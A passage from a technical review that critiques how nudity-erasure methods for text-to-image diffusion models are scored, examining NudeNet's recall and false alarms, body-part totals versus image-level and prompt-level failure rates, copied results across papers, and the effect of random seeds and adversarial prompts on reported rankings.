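The evidence on small or poor-quality figures is weaker. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) reports that NudeNet missed between 4.4% and 14.4% of unsafe generated images and, after an inspection of the misses, attributes them to low image quality and small body parts. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to label each of 8,015 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared the labels with those of four classifiers, including NudeNet. They attributed some disagreements to abstract or artistic content and to image quality. In *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also found disagreements on abstract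 and artistic images, but they compared people with three other classifiers, not NudeNet. These explanations are plausible, but none of the three papers varies size or quality while keeping the rest of the picture the same.

Some apparent misses are labelling errors. *ReVision* (2026) compares three vision-language judges on images labelled nude because their prompts asked for nudity. The judges flagged 59.3%, 74.1% and 98.2% of them. When the researchers looked at the images, many of the men labelled nude were clothed or only partly undressed, so the judge with the highest score may have been flagging too much. The audit's larger test has the same weakness, because it also sorts its generated images by prompt.

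Adding a second detector can reduce misses. *SHIFT* counts an I2P image as inappropriate if Q16 flags it or if NudeNet finds any of nine exposed categories. On the audit's generated images, NudeNet caught 56.9% and Q16 caught 5.8%, so together they would catch about 59% if their misses were independent. That is a small gain over NudeNet alone, and the combined test also includes the false alarms from both detectors.

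### Correcting a removal score for missed images

If a tester knows how often the detector errs, it is possible to estimate how many images really show nudity. Let $p$ be the true share of nude images, $R$ the detector's image-level recall and $f$ its false-positive rate. The share of images it flags, $q$, includes correct detections and false alarms:

$$q=pR+(1-p)f$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{q-f}{R-f}$$

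Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test is imperfect. On the audit's generated images, $R$ was 56.9% and $f$ was 0.24%. If NudeNet flags 10% of a removal method's images, the estimated true share is $(10-0.24)/(56.9-0.24)$, or about 17%.

The correction also magnifies random error. With 300 images, a flagged share of 10% has a margin of about 3.4 points either way, which becomes 6 points after the correction. Any uncertainty about the detector's own error rates would widen the margin further.

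A bigger problem is that the error rates may not apply to the images being tested. Gandikota and colleagues found exposed parts in 17% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from I2P. Correcting this figure with the audit's error rates gives 29%. But when Chen and colleagues had experts label one image per I2P prompt from the same model, only 15.5% showed nudity, which is much closer to the uncorrected figure. Gandikota and colleagues counted bellies, feet and armpits, which the audit did not, so they probably flagged many images that the experts would consider clean. A tester therefore needs error rates measured with the same categories and threshold, on similar images.

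False alarms can be far more common than in the audit. NudeNet's accuracy on the 8,015 expert-labelled images was 81.8%, or 1,459 errors. Only 1,286 of the images showed nudity, so even if NudeNet had missed every one, the other 173 errors would be false alarms. The false-positive rate was therefore at least 2.6%, at least ten times the audit's 0.24%.

The false-positive rate can be even higher on an altered generator's output. Under one attack, NudeNet flagged 30.5% of the images from the method in *VisualErase*, but a stricter check for recognisable anatomy found none. Correcting the 30.5% with the audit's rates would suggest that 53% of the images contained nudity. The stricter check's measured recall was only 78.9%, but it's unlikely to have missed that many.

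Many papers report the percentage reduction from the base model instead of estimating the true share. If false alarms are negligible and recall stays the same, recall cancels out of this figure. Suppose the true share of nude images falls from 80% to 20%, a reduction of 75%. At a recall of 57%, the flagged shares are 45.6% and 11.4%, and the reduction is still 75%. False alarms make the reduction look smaller because they add to both shares and matter more when few images are nude. With a false-positive rate of 2.6%, the measured reduction would be 71%.

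Image-level recall may change after removal. Suppose the detector finds 40% of visible parts, its misses are independent, and each nude image from the base model shows three parts. The detector then catches 78% of the nude images. If removal leaves only one visible part in each image that is still nude, the detector catches 40% of those images. It still finds 40% of visible parts, but each image now gives it one chance instead of three.

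In the earlier example of a fall from 80% to 20%, the flagged share now drops from 63% to 8%, so the measured reduction is 87% instead of 75%. In a more extreme case, removal leaves one part exposed in every image that was nude before. The true share of nude images doesn't change, but the measured reduction is 49%.

So a method that removes some body parts but leaves others gets more credit than it should, even under the image-level score, which is supposed to be strict. A method that either clears an image completely or leaves it untouched doesn't get this advantage.

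There is some evidence that a detector's recall differs between erasure methods. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* gives scores from both NudeNet and ImageGuard, a vision-language judge, for the same nudity prompts. For ESD, the reduction from the base model is 90% with NudeNet and 84% with ImageGuard. For RECE, which edits the model's weights with a formula, it is 84% with NudeNet and 88% with ImageGuard. If each tool missed a constant share of nudity and raised no false alarms, the two tools would give the same reduction for each method. However, the percentages are consistent with a test of only 300 images. If that was the size, NudeNet flagged 9 of ESD's images and 14 of RECE's, so a few images either way could account for much of the difference.

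## Body-part totals on the I2P prompts

Many papers that test removal on I2P count exposed body parts rather than images and rank methods by the total. The ranking depends heavily on which parts they count. In the table that later papers copy most visibly, armpits, bellies and feet make up just over half of the base model's total.

### From ESD's images to MACE's detections

Gandikota and colleagues counted images in their own 2023 test of ESD. Their chart has a bar for each of nine categories of exposed body part, showing the percentage change from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the number of images in which NudeNet detected that part. An image with exposed breasts and an exposed belly affects two bars, but the chart has no total across the bars. Their overall result, the fall from 796 to 134, counts whole images. Stable Diffusion 2.0, retrained on filtered data, produced 417.

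The fall to 134 is a reduction of 83%, with ESD at its weakest setting. Raising the strength from 1 to 3 increased the reduction to 88%, and a strength of 10 increased it to 92%. But a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7% at the weakest setting, 14% at the middle one and 34% at the strongest. If a rival paper lists results for "ESD" without a strength, they could come from any of these settings.

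*ConceptPrune* (2024), which removes the neurons that respond most to a concept, uses the same kind of count. It reports nudity for 47 of the 4,703 prompts, down from 796, a reduction of 94.1%. It reports a reduction of 88% for ESD, which matches the figure for the middle strength. The paper counts prompts, while Gandikota and colleagues count images, but the two counts are equivalent with one image per prompt.

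*MACE* (2024) replaced the image count with the total number of exposed body parts detected. Its method, also called MACE, trains a small add-on for each unwanted concept and then merges the add-ons into the generator. To test it on nudity, the researchers generated images from all 4,703 prompts and ran NudeNet on them at a threshold of 0.6. Their table gives counts for eight exposed parts (the nine that ESD used, minus the anus) and the total. The total is 743 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 111 for MACE, the lowest in the table.

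The description of the experiment contains no argument for adding up body parts. According to it, the test adopts the setting of Selective Amnesia, an earlier removal method, and the table takes that method's figures from the paper that introduced it. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) still ranks methods by the total number of detected items. Comparability is a reasonable motive for using the sum, but it doesn't make the sum a good measure of nudity.

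Some papers also switch between counting body parts and counting images. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) uses NudeNet to sort its findings by body part, then concludes that MACE and ESD still generate a small number of "explicit images". *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) charts the number of detected body parts but describes the base model's bar for female breasts as more than 320 images. However, it also gives the share of flagged images at four thresholds.

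### Copied rows and fresh runs

A shared format lets researchers copy published results for competing methods instead of running those methods again. The NudeNet figures in *RealEra* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2024) for the two unaltered generators and all eight earlier methods match MACE's table in every column. Deng and colleagues' table has the same figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six earlier methods, though they mark only two of those rows as coming from other papers.

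Copying results from another paper can bring in the wrong variant of a method. ESD has two variants: ESD-x changes the layers that connect the picture to the words of the prompt, and ESD-u changes the others. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity, because nudity has to be removed even when the prompt doesn't mention it. In MACE's table, ESD-u has a total of 123 and ESD-x has 315. Deng and colleagues list a single "ESD" with a total of 315 and the same values as ESD-x in all eight columns, so their comparison uses ESD-x rather than the variant recommended for nudity.

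The same method can get quite different totals when it is run again. *Semantic Surgery* (2025), which edits the numerical encoding of the prompt before image generation, and *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* both report totals for MACE on all 4,703 prompts.

| Paper | Parts counted | Threshold | MACE's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MACE* | 8 | 0.6 | 111 |
| *Semantic Surgery* | 8 | 0.6 | 123 |
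| *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* | 6 | 0.75 | 74 |

The total of 74 is actually the worst result, although it looks like the best because it comes from a shorter list and a stricter threshold. It is about twice the 36 detections in MACE's own table for the same six categories, counting the missing anus column as zero, and raising the threshold to 0.75 could only reduce that 36. Most of the gap comes from genitalia, with 40 detections against 9. Something other than the listed settings must differ, such as the random seeds, the version of NudeNet or how the researchers trained MACE.

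*Semantic Surgery* uses the same threshold and number of categories as MACE's table, and its total for MACE is only slightly higher, at 123 instead of 111. But its total for ESD-u is 55, less than half of the 123 in MACE's table. MACE therefore does better than ESD-u in its own paper but worse in *Semantic Surgery*. For MACE, *Semantic Surgery* also prints the same two scores on ordinary images as MACE's table, to the last digit, so it seems to have copied those scores and measured the nudity again.

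Even the base model's figures are inconsistent. Gandikota and colleagues found exposed parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which means at least 796 detections in total. MACE's table gives a total of 743 for the same model and prompts. The extra category in ESD's list could explain the gap only if at least 53 images had an exposed anus and no other listed part. A looser threshold or a different version of NudeNet is a far more likely explanation.

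Other papers use fewer prompts. *ACE* (2025) counts body parts in images from 856 I2P prompts with explicit labels, and *ScaleErasure* uses the 931 prompts that I2P labels as sexual. Its base model is Infinity-2B, a newer kind of generator that builds a picture from coarse to fine, and the total for that model is 1,042 detections, more than one per image. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 743 detections on the full set, about one for every six images, so a fall of 100 detections would mean very different things in the two tests.

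### Which parts decide the ranking

RealEra extends the removal to words and phrases close in meaning to the unwanted concept. Its total of 93 is lower than MACE's 111, and Liu, An and colleagues conclude that RealEra generates the least explicit content. The table below shows the totals recalculated for shorter lists of body parts. It also includes ESD-u and Forget-It-All, the method from Deng and colleagues, for comparison.

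| Parts counted | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ESD-u | MACE | RealEra | Forget-It-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 743 | 123 | 111 | 93 | 32 |
| Without armpits, belly and feet | 362 | 42 | 36 | 31 | 22 |
| Also without male breasts | 320 | 34 | 27 | 31 | 21 |
| Also without male genitalia | 313 | 32 | 20 | 29 | 13 |

RealEra's total is 18 detections lower than MACE's, and bellies account for 13 of that difference. RealEra has more detections than MACE for female breasts (23 against 16) and female genitalia (4 against 2). Without armpits, bellies, feet and male breasts, MACE has the lower total, with 27 detections against RealEra's 31.

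That reversal is due entirely to the count of male breasts, which is nine for MACE and zero for RealEra, so a tester who uses the six-category list from the 2025 audit would still put RealEra ahead, by 31 to 36. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on whether a man's bare chest counts as nudity, which is a question about social norms.

Leaving out male genitalia as well is harder to justify, because they are not harmless. But NudeNet's detections in that category are unreliable, as Gandikota and colleagues found when they checked them by hand. NudeNet counted seven in MACE's images and seven in the base model's, so MACE may have removed none, or the base model's seven may have been false detections.

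These differences are also small enough to be due to chance. If detections were independent of one another, the usual 95% margin for the difference between two counts $a$ and $b$ would be roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{a+b}$$

Neither RealEra nor MACE has a convincing lead on these figures. The margin of error on the difference between totals of 111 and 93 is 28 detections either way, more than the gap of 18. For 27 and 31, the margin is about 15 and the gap is 4. Several detections often come from one picture, which widens the margin, although using the same prompts and seeds for both methods would narrow it.

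Small changes in a method's own settings can matter just as much. *ScaleErasure* steers an image toward a written description of something safe. The total was 215 when that description was "a fully clothed person" and 168 when it was "a modestly dressed person". The paper reasonably calls these results comparable, but papers also claim to outperform other methods on the basis of smaller differences.

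Forget-It-All has a clear lead over MACE on the full list, with 79 fewer detections (71% fewer). However, feet account for 37 of those 79, bellies for 17 and armpits for 11. For buttocks, female breasts and genitalia together, the parts most people worry about, Forget-It-All has 21 detections to MACE's 27. That is an advantage of 22% at best, because the difference is within the margin for chance.

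*ScaleErasure* reports that UCE, which edits the model's weights with a formula, cuts the body-part total from 1,042 to 646. The last column of the table below counts only buttocks, female breasts, male and female genitalia, and the anus.

| Method | All nine parts | Five most sexual parts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1,042 | 303 |
| SLD-medium | 744 | 201 |
| UCE | 646 | 345 |
| RECE | 549 | 278 |
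| SLD-strong | 474 | 153 |
| ESD-x | 466 | 146 |
| ESD-u | 296 | 82 |
| ScaleErasure | 182 | 46 |

UCE's total falls by 38%, but its count of sexual parts (the last column) rises from 303 to 345. Armpits fall from 485 to 104, which accounts for 381 of the total's drop of 396. Female breasts rise from 283 to 303 and female genitalia from 2 to 13. Chance could produce a change of about 50 in the count of sexual parts, so the rise of 42 may not mean that UCE made the nudity worse, but there is no sign that UCE reduced it.

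*ScaleErasure* lists female parts separately in its main results, where their total rises from 285 to 316. The paper doesn't discuss the increase.

SLD-medium, a moderate setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, has the highest total of any method in the table, but it leaves fewer sexual parts than UCE or RECE. Someone choosing among these three by total would pick RECE, which leaves 77 more sexual parts than SLD-medium.

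This doesn't show that UCE fails in general, because the researchers had to adapt the older methods to Infinity-2B, and the changes may have weakened UCE. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, MACE's table shows that UCE cut the combined count of buttocks, female breasts and genitalia from 320 to 51. A shorter list of body parts also doesn't always change the result. ScaleErasure's reduction is 83% on all nine parts and 85% on the five, and it ranks first on both lists.

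Including the milder parts is useful to someone who wants generated people to be modestly dressed, because a drop in exposed bellies and armpits shows that the method is putting more clothes on people, even in pictures that were never nude. But a method gets the same credit for covering an armpit as for covering genitalia. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* implicitly accepts that the parts differ in importance when it excuses its own method's higher count for feet by calling feet a less sensitive body part.

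### What the columns show

The breakdown by body part is the best thing about these tables because it shows which kinds of exposure a method leaves behind. MACE cuts detections of female breasts by 94%, from 266 to 16, but detections of feet by only 38%, from 63 to 39. Feet make up more than a third of the remaining detections. An image-level score that included feet would count an image of a barefoot person as a failure, and the score alone wouldn't show why.

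Stable Diffusion 2.1, another version trained on filtered images, shows a different pattern. Compared with version 1.4, detections of female breasts fall from 266 to 177 and those of female genitalia from 18 to 9, while detections of male breasts rise from 42 to 57. A researcher trying to improve the training data would want these separate counts, because the overall total, which falls from 743 to 586, doesn't show the difference between the sexes.

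Percentages for single body parts can be misleading when there are few detections. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only seven detections of male genitalia, so one more or one fewer changes the result by about 14 percentage points. Forget-It-All has eight, so its 14% increase is a difference of one detection.

Body-part totals are also less distorted by a detector that misses many exposed parts, as NudeNet does. If the detector finds the same share of exposed parts before and after removal, and raises no false alarms, that share cancels out of the percentage reduction. In the earlier example, removal left one of three exposed parts in every image, and the image count fell by 49% although every image was still nude. The body-part total would fall by 67%, matching the two thirds of parts actually removed.

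### How many images a total covers

A body-part total is the number of flagged images, $n$, multiplied by the average number of detections in each, $m$:

$$T=n\times m$$

A 90% reduction in total detections could mean that nine in ten of the flagged images are now clean, or that every one of them is still flagged but has one detection instead of ten.

If each column counts an image once, however many boxes of that type it contains, the number of flagged images is at least the largest column count and at most the total across columns. That range is 39 to 111 for MACE and 37 to 93 for RealEra. RealEra could therefore have left exposed parts in more than twice as many images as MACE, or in only a third as many.

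If the columns count boxes, the uncertainty is greater, because one crowded image can add dozens of detections. A beach scene with six people, each showing a belly and two armpits, would add 18, which equals RealEra's lead over MACE, even though the picture might contain no nudity. MACE's table labels its figures only as detected quantities, which could mean boxes or images.

*ScaleErasure* is unusual in reporting both a body-part total and an image-level rate for the same method. The body-part total is 182, and the image-level rate is 9.99%, or 93 of the 931 images. The paper calls this rate an attack success rate, although the prompts are ordinary I2P prompts, not adversarial ones. If both figures come from the same NudeNet findings, the flagged images average about two detections each.

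On the same assumption, the table must count boxes. It lists 98 exposed armpits, and 98 separate images can't fit into 93.

The image-level figure also includes many images flagged only for armpits, bellies or feet. ScaleErasure leaves only 47 detections in the six-category list, so at most 47 of the 93 flagged images can show one of those parts. At least 46 must have been flagged for a milder part alone. The image-level rate for the six categories would therefore be 5% or less. Counting images keeps a picture with many detections from inflating the total, but it doesn't correct for a list that includes too many body parts.

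### Two meanings of "defense success rate"

Papers often turn totals into percentages. *VCE* (2025), a removal method for generators that build a picture piece by piece, reports 82.9% fewer nude body parts than the original model at a threshold of 0.6. A figure like this resembles a success rate, and "defense success rate" can be a name for it:

$$D_{\text{parts}}=1-\frac{T_{\text{after}}}{T_{\text{base}}}$$

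The same name can also describe the share of generated images in which the detector finds nothing:

$$D_{\text{images}}=1-\frac{n_{\text{after}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images tested. The two rates have different units, and only $D_{\text{parts}}$ compares the altered model with the base model. An unaltered model therefore scores zero on $D_{\text{parts}}$, while $D_{\text{images}}$ counts every prompt that never produced nudity as a success.

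That credit is very large on I2P. In Gandikota and colleagues' test, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced exposed body parts in 796 of 4,703 images, so its image-level defense success rate is 83.1% with nothing removed. In MACE's table, ESD-u reduces the number of exposed body parts from 743 to 123, or by 83.4%. A reported defense success rate of 83% could therefore come from a fairly good removal method or from no removal at all.

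ESD's own result of 134 flagged images becomes 97.2% under the image-level formula. ScaleErasure gets 82.5% by detections and 90.0% by images. The image-level rate is higher in both cases, but it would be lower for a method that removed all but one of several exposed parts from every image.

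## Image and prompt failure rates in robustness tests

In a robustness test, researchers look for prompts that make a generator produce nudity again after it seems to have stopped. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial test prompts that still produce the removed content. Each prompt or image is scored once, as a success or a failure, and researchers rarely count individual body parts.

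Liu and colleagues cite three papers as precedent for the at-least-one rule in their audit of NudeNet. Two introduce attacks, and the third introduces a removal method called SalUn. None is a close precedent for the rule.

### What the three precedents score

*Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates three images for every prompt and counts the prompt as a failure if any of them is unsafe. It judges nudity with NudeNet's whole-image classifier, which doesn't name body parts, at a threshold of 0.45. The audit also counts a failure after one hit, but in this paper a hit is one unsafe image out of three. The citation therefore supports the one-hit rule but not the audit's unit.

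*To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tests an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk on 142 nudity prompts from I2P and reports the share of prompts for which NudeNet detects nudity in the altered generator's output. The main text gives no detection threshold or list of body parts. It also sets no minimum number of detections, so a single exposed part presumably counts.

SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most to the unwanted concept, is probably the weakest precedent. Its nudity results seem to follow the format of ESD's chart, with a separate image count for each exposed body part. If so, none of the counts is based on a single pass-or-fail judgment of each image.

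The two attack papers also differ in how they treat prompts that fail without any attack. Chin and colleagues exclude them, keeping only the 361 of 854 nudity prompts for which ordinary Stable Diffusion produces an unsafe image and ESD produces only safe ones. Zhang and colleagues include such prompts and count their failures along with those the attack causes. Zhang and colleagues report a 70% success rate for Chin and colleagues' attack on ESD, while Chin and colleagues report 51% or 47%, depending on the variant. The two tests use different prompts, so the treatment of failures without an attack may explain only part of the gap.

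Chin and colleagues then apply the at-least-one rule a second time. The attack's two variants turn each original prompt into two different adversarial prompts, and a combined score counts the original as a failure if either one works. The combined rate against ESD is 67%. Each original prompt is now judged on six images instead of three, so a reader who compares the 67% with another paper's single-attack rate will think ESD is weaker than it is.

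### What a yes-or-no verdict gains and loses

A single pass-or-fail result per prompt suits robustness tests well, because someone who wants a nude picture from a supposedly safe generator needs only one success. If the generator covers three body parts out of four, the attack has still worked, and a score of 75% would be misleading.

Choosing the prompts in advance also gives the failure rate a sensible baseline. Unmodified Stable Diffusion fails on every prompt in Chin and colleagues' filtered set, because the set includes only prompts on which it fails. On the full I2P set, it passes most of the time even without any content removal.

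Models can remain vulnerable to attack when removal is partial. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) reports that ESD cut the share of nude images on ordinary I2P prompts from 17.80% to 3.78%. However, UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded against ESD on 106 of 142 prompts (74.65%), compared with 111 (78.17%) for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so ESD gave almost no protection against this attack.

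The attack may undo almost everything that ESD did, or it may bring back less explicit pictures, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose each of the base model's 111 images shows three exposed parts and each of ESD's 106 shows one. The number of exposed parts then falls by 68%, from 333 to 106, while the success rate barely changes. That difference would matter to a researcher trying to improve ESD, but probably not to a company deciding whether to release the generator.

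### Image-level rules in 2026 papers

In several 2026 papers, each image passes or fails as a whole, but the criteria for failure differ. Some rows of the table give only the threshold or only the number of categories.

| Paper | An image fails if NudeNet reports |
|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, on I2P | any of four categories above 0.45 |
| Lee and colleagues, on other prompts | any of six categories above 0.45 |
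| *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* | any listed category at 0.45 |
| *VisualErase* | a listed category at 0.45 |
| *SHIFT* | any of nine categories at 0.6 (Q16 can also fail it) |
| *ScaleErasure* | any of nine categories |
| *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* | any of four categories |

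Thresholds go as high as 0.8, in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. The effect of the threshold also depends on the category list. If NudeNet finds only an exposed belly, with a confidence of 0.7, the picture fails under a nine-category list at a threshold of 0.6 but passes at 0.8. Under a six-category list, it passes at either threshold.

Lists with the same number of nudity categories can also differ in which body parts they include. Lee and colleagues count male and female breasts and genitalia on I2P, so a picture of a bare-chested man fails and a picture of bare buttocks passes. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure* also uses four categories but leaves out male breasts, so both pictures pass.

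In 2024, Chin and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.45 to the probability that a whole picture is unsafe, while Lee and colleagues apply it to single body parts. Lee and colleagues call their tool a classifier, but the categories they list are those of the detector. A score of 0.45 doesn't necessarily mean the same thing in both tools, and the later papers may have copied the number.

A paper's figures are hard to compare when its list of categories changes between tests. For unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4, Lee and colleagues report 17.80% (about 837 images) on the full I2P set with four categories, and 24.81% (about 231 images) on a subset of 931 prompts with six. At least 606 nude images must come from the other 3,772 prompts, a rate of at least 16%, even though the list for the full set is shorter. If the subset is the 931 prompts that I2P labels as sexual, it's strange that the other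 prompts produce nudity nearly as often. Some other setting may have changed between the two tests.

An "attack success rate" does not always measure an attack, since Lee and colleagues and *ScaleErasure* both report one for ordinary I2P prompts. When the tests do use attacks, how closely papers agree depends on the attack. Against ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds 76% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' test, 75% in Lee and colleagues' and 76% in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*. But with another attack, Ring-A-Bell, Lee and colleagues get 79% on one of their three sets of prompts, while *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* reports 46%. The two papers use different Ring-A-Bell prompts, so both figures could be correct.

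### Two hundred prompts with twenty seeds each

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* keeps the prompt the same and changes the random noise from which the generator starts each picture, whereas an attack changes the prompt. A number called the seed determines the noise, so the same prompt and seed always give the same picture. Most tests use one seed per prompt.

The researchers tested each method on 200 nudity prompts from the Six-CD benchmark. They generated one image per prompt with the benchmark's own seed (200 images), and then 20 per prompt with random seeds (4,000 images). They scored the images with NudeNet and with Open-NSFW2, a classifier that scores the whole image, and counted any Open-NSFW2 score above 0.5 as a failure.

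Five students also labeled images as nude or not nude. The images came from 100 prompts with 20 seeds each, or 2,000 images per method. The paper doesn't report how many of the five looked at each image or how disagreements were settled.

The table gives the share of images that failed, calculated from the published counts.

| Method | NudeNet, 1 seed | NudeNet, 20 seeds | Open-NSFW2, 1 seed | Open-NSFW2, 20 seeds | People, 20 seeds |
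|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 68.5% | 67.5% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| UCE | 17.5% | 17.2% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 49.7% |
| EAP | 10.5% | 9.9% | 32.5% | 28.6% | 37.0% |
| Receler | 3.5% | 6.3% | 19.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| ACE | 5.5% | 5.7% | 14.0% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| ESD | 4.5% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 12.8% | 24.0% |

By NudeNet's count, Receler drops from first place to third when testers use 20 seeds instead of one. With one seed, Receler fails on 7 of 200 images, ESD on 9 and ACE on 11. With 20 seeds, ESD fails on 212 of 4,000 images, ACE on 227 and Receler on 251.

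The NudeNet counts alone don't prove that single-seed tests are misleading. A difference of two failures in 200 images could easily be chance. If Receler's true failure rate is 6.3%, a set of 200 images will contain 12 or 13 failures on average, and 7 is not unusual. Even the 39-image gap over 4,000 images is slightly smaller than the usual 95% margin of about 42 for two independent counts.

With Open-NSFW2, the ranking does not reverse, and Receler fails more often than ESD both with one seed (39 images to 28) and with 20 (693 to 510). The human labels also favor ESD, with 480 nude images to Receler's 660. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap of 180. The margin of error would be about 66 if the images were independent, and dependence between images from the same prompt would have to make it almost three times as wide to cover the gap. ESD is therefore probably better on these prompts,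 and Receler's one-seed lead was probably luck.

Using more seeds hardly changes the failure rates. ESD's rate on Open-NSFW2 goes from 14.0% to 12.8%, and UCE's rate on NudeNet from 17.5% to 17.2%. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* warns that tests with a fixed seed create a "safety illusion". That is fair for any single prompt, since a prompt that passes once may fail on the next try, but less fair for the average over 200 prompts, which can be estimated from one seed without obvious bias, though with a wide margin of error.

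### What the human labels add

People found far more nudity than NudeNet did, and the relative difference was much larger after removal. The failure rate measured by NudeNet was three quarters of the rate measured by people for the unaltered model (67.5% against 90.0%), less than a quarter for ESD (5.3% against 24.0%), and about a fifth for Receler. ESD reduced the failure rate by 92% according to NudeNet and by 73% according to people.

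The comparison is approximate because the human labels cover 100 prompts and the NudeNet scores cover 200. But the difference in prompts is unlikely to explain why the gap is so much larger for the altered models than for the base model.

This is the best evidence so far that NudeNet's recall falls after removal, which would happen if altered generators left fewer or stranger body parts in each image. The students may also have labeled some half-dressed figures nude when no listed body part was visible. They gave each image only one label, so the labels can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

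The automated detectors and human labels agree more on the order of the methods than on the percentages. With 20 seeds, NudeNet and the human labels rank the five removal methods identically: ESD, ACE, Receler, EAP and UCE. Open-NSFW2 swaps only ESD and ACE, which are nearly tied on every measure. But people found about twice as much nudity in ESD's images as Open-NSFW2 did, so the paper's claim that the human labels closely match its automated results is reasonable for the ranking but doesn't hold for the amount of nudity.

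The measures also disagree on the size of the improvements. The paper proposes a change to training that concentrates on the noise that still triggers nudity. With this change, nude images fall by 61% for ESD and 53% for Receler according to Open-NSFW2, but by 89% and 34% according to the human labels. NudeNet shows a slightly larger drop for Receler (59%) than for ESD (56%), but it also guided the training, so a method could learn to avoid detection without removing the nudity.

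### From the image to the prompt

All of these are image-level rates, and a prompt-level score such as Chin and colleagues' would be higher. ESD's image-level failure rate on NudeNet over 20 seeds is 5.3%. If images failed independently of one another, the share of prompts with at least one failure would rise with the number of images drawn per prompt, from about 15% for three images ($1-0.947^3$) to 66% for twenty.

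The independence assumption is wrong, though, because prompts differ. A prompt that describes a naked body is more likely to fail with any seed than one that only hints at it, and a removal method may handle some wordings better than others. If prompt $q$ has its own failure rate $p_q$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all $Q$ prompts, the prompt-level rate for $K$ images per prompt is

$$F_{\text{prompt}}=1-\frac{1}{Q}\sum_q(1-p_q)^K\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^K$$

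The two sides are equal only if all prompts have the same failure rate (or if $K$ is 1). Otherwise the right-hand side, which treats all images as independent, is too high, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a tenth of the prompts fail on 53% of their images and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is still 5.3% per image, but only 9% of prompts fail at least once in three images, and 10% in twenty.

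The failure counts alone don't show how failures are spread across prompts. ESD's 212 failures could all come from 11 of the 200 prompts, or every prompt could have at least one. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* doesn't report how many prompts failed at least once, but it does measure how often the prompts that passed with the benchmark's seed fail with 20 other seeds. On Open-NSFW2, ESD's failure rate for these prompts is 7%, compared with 12.8% for all prompts.

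The rate for the remaining prompts follows from those two figures. ESD failed on 28 prompts with the first seed and passed on 172. If the 172 fail 7% of the time and the overall rate is 12.75%, the 28 must fail about

$$\frac{200\times12.75\%-172\times7\%}{28}\approx48\%$$

of the time. So a prompt that fails once is roughly seven times as likely to fail again as a prompt that passed. The same calculation gives 39% against 12% for Receler.

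Chin and colleagues' results show the same clustering under attack. They tried adversarial prompts of three different lengths and again counted an original prompt as a failure if any length worked. Against ESD, the separate success rates were 55%, 51% and 59%. If these successes were independent, the combined rate would have been 91%, but it was 78%. For the other three generators they tested, the combined rate was 8 to 10 points below the independent prediction. The combined rates are lower because attacks of different lengths tend to succeed on the same prompts.

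Clustering can also change which method looks better. Suppose one method fails on 5% of images for every prompt, and another fails on every image for 10% of prompts and on no images for the rest. The first method has the lower image-level failure rate, 5% compared with 10%. But with twenty images per prompt, it fails at least once on 64% of prompts, while the second still fails on 10%.

ESD and ACE have almost equal image failure rates on Open-NSFW2, at 12.8% and 12.3%, but ACE probably fails on fewer prompts. Both failed on 28 prompts with the first seed. The prompts that passed fail later 7% of the time with ESD and 4% with ACE, so ACE's failures are more concentrated. Even if all 28 initially failing prompts fail again, these rates put the prompt-level failure rate over twenty images at no more than about 80% for ESD and 62% for ACE. The true rates could be well below these limits, so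 ACE's advantage is not certain. Counting the prompts that failed at least once in the existing 4,000 images per method would show whether ACE fails on fewer.

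## The same images scored by NudeNet and by a second judge

In the 20-seed study, people found more nudity than NudeNet did. Some 2026 papers report the opposite: NudeNet flagged several times as many images as a second judge. The second judge is usually a vision-language judge, a model that answers a question about an image. Both tools score the same images, so prompts and seeds can't explain the gap. Either one tool is wrong about many images, or the two apply different definitions of nudity.

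### Clothed people on FLUX.1-dev

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name that retrains only the text encoder, the part of a generator that turns the prompt into numbers. The retraining makes the encoding of a prompt for a nude person hard to tell apart from that of a prompt for a clothed one. Because the rest of the generator stays the same, the researchers could train encoders for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and load them into FLUX.1-dev, a generator from another family, without further training.

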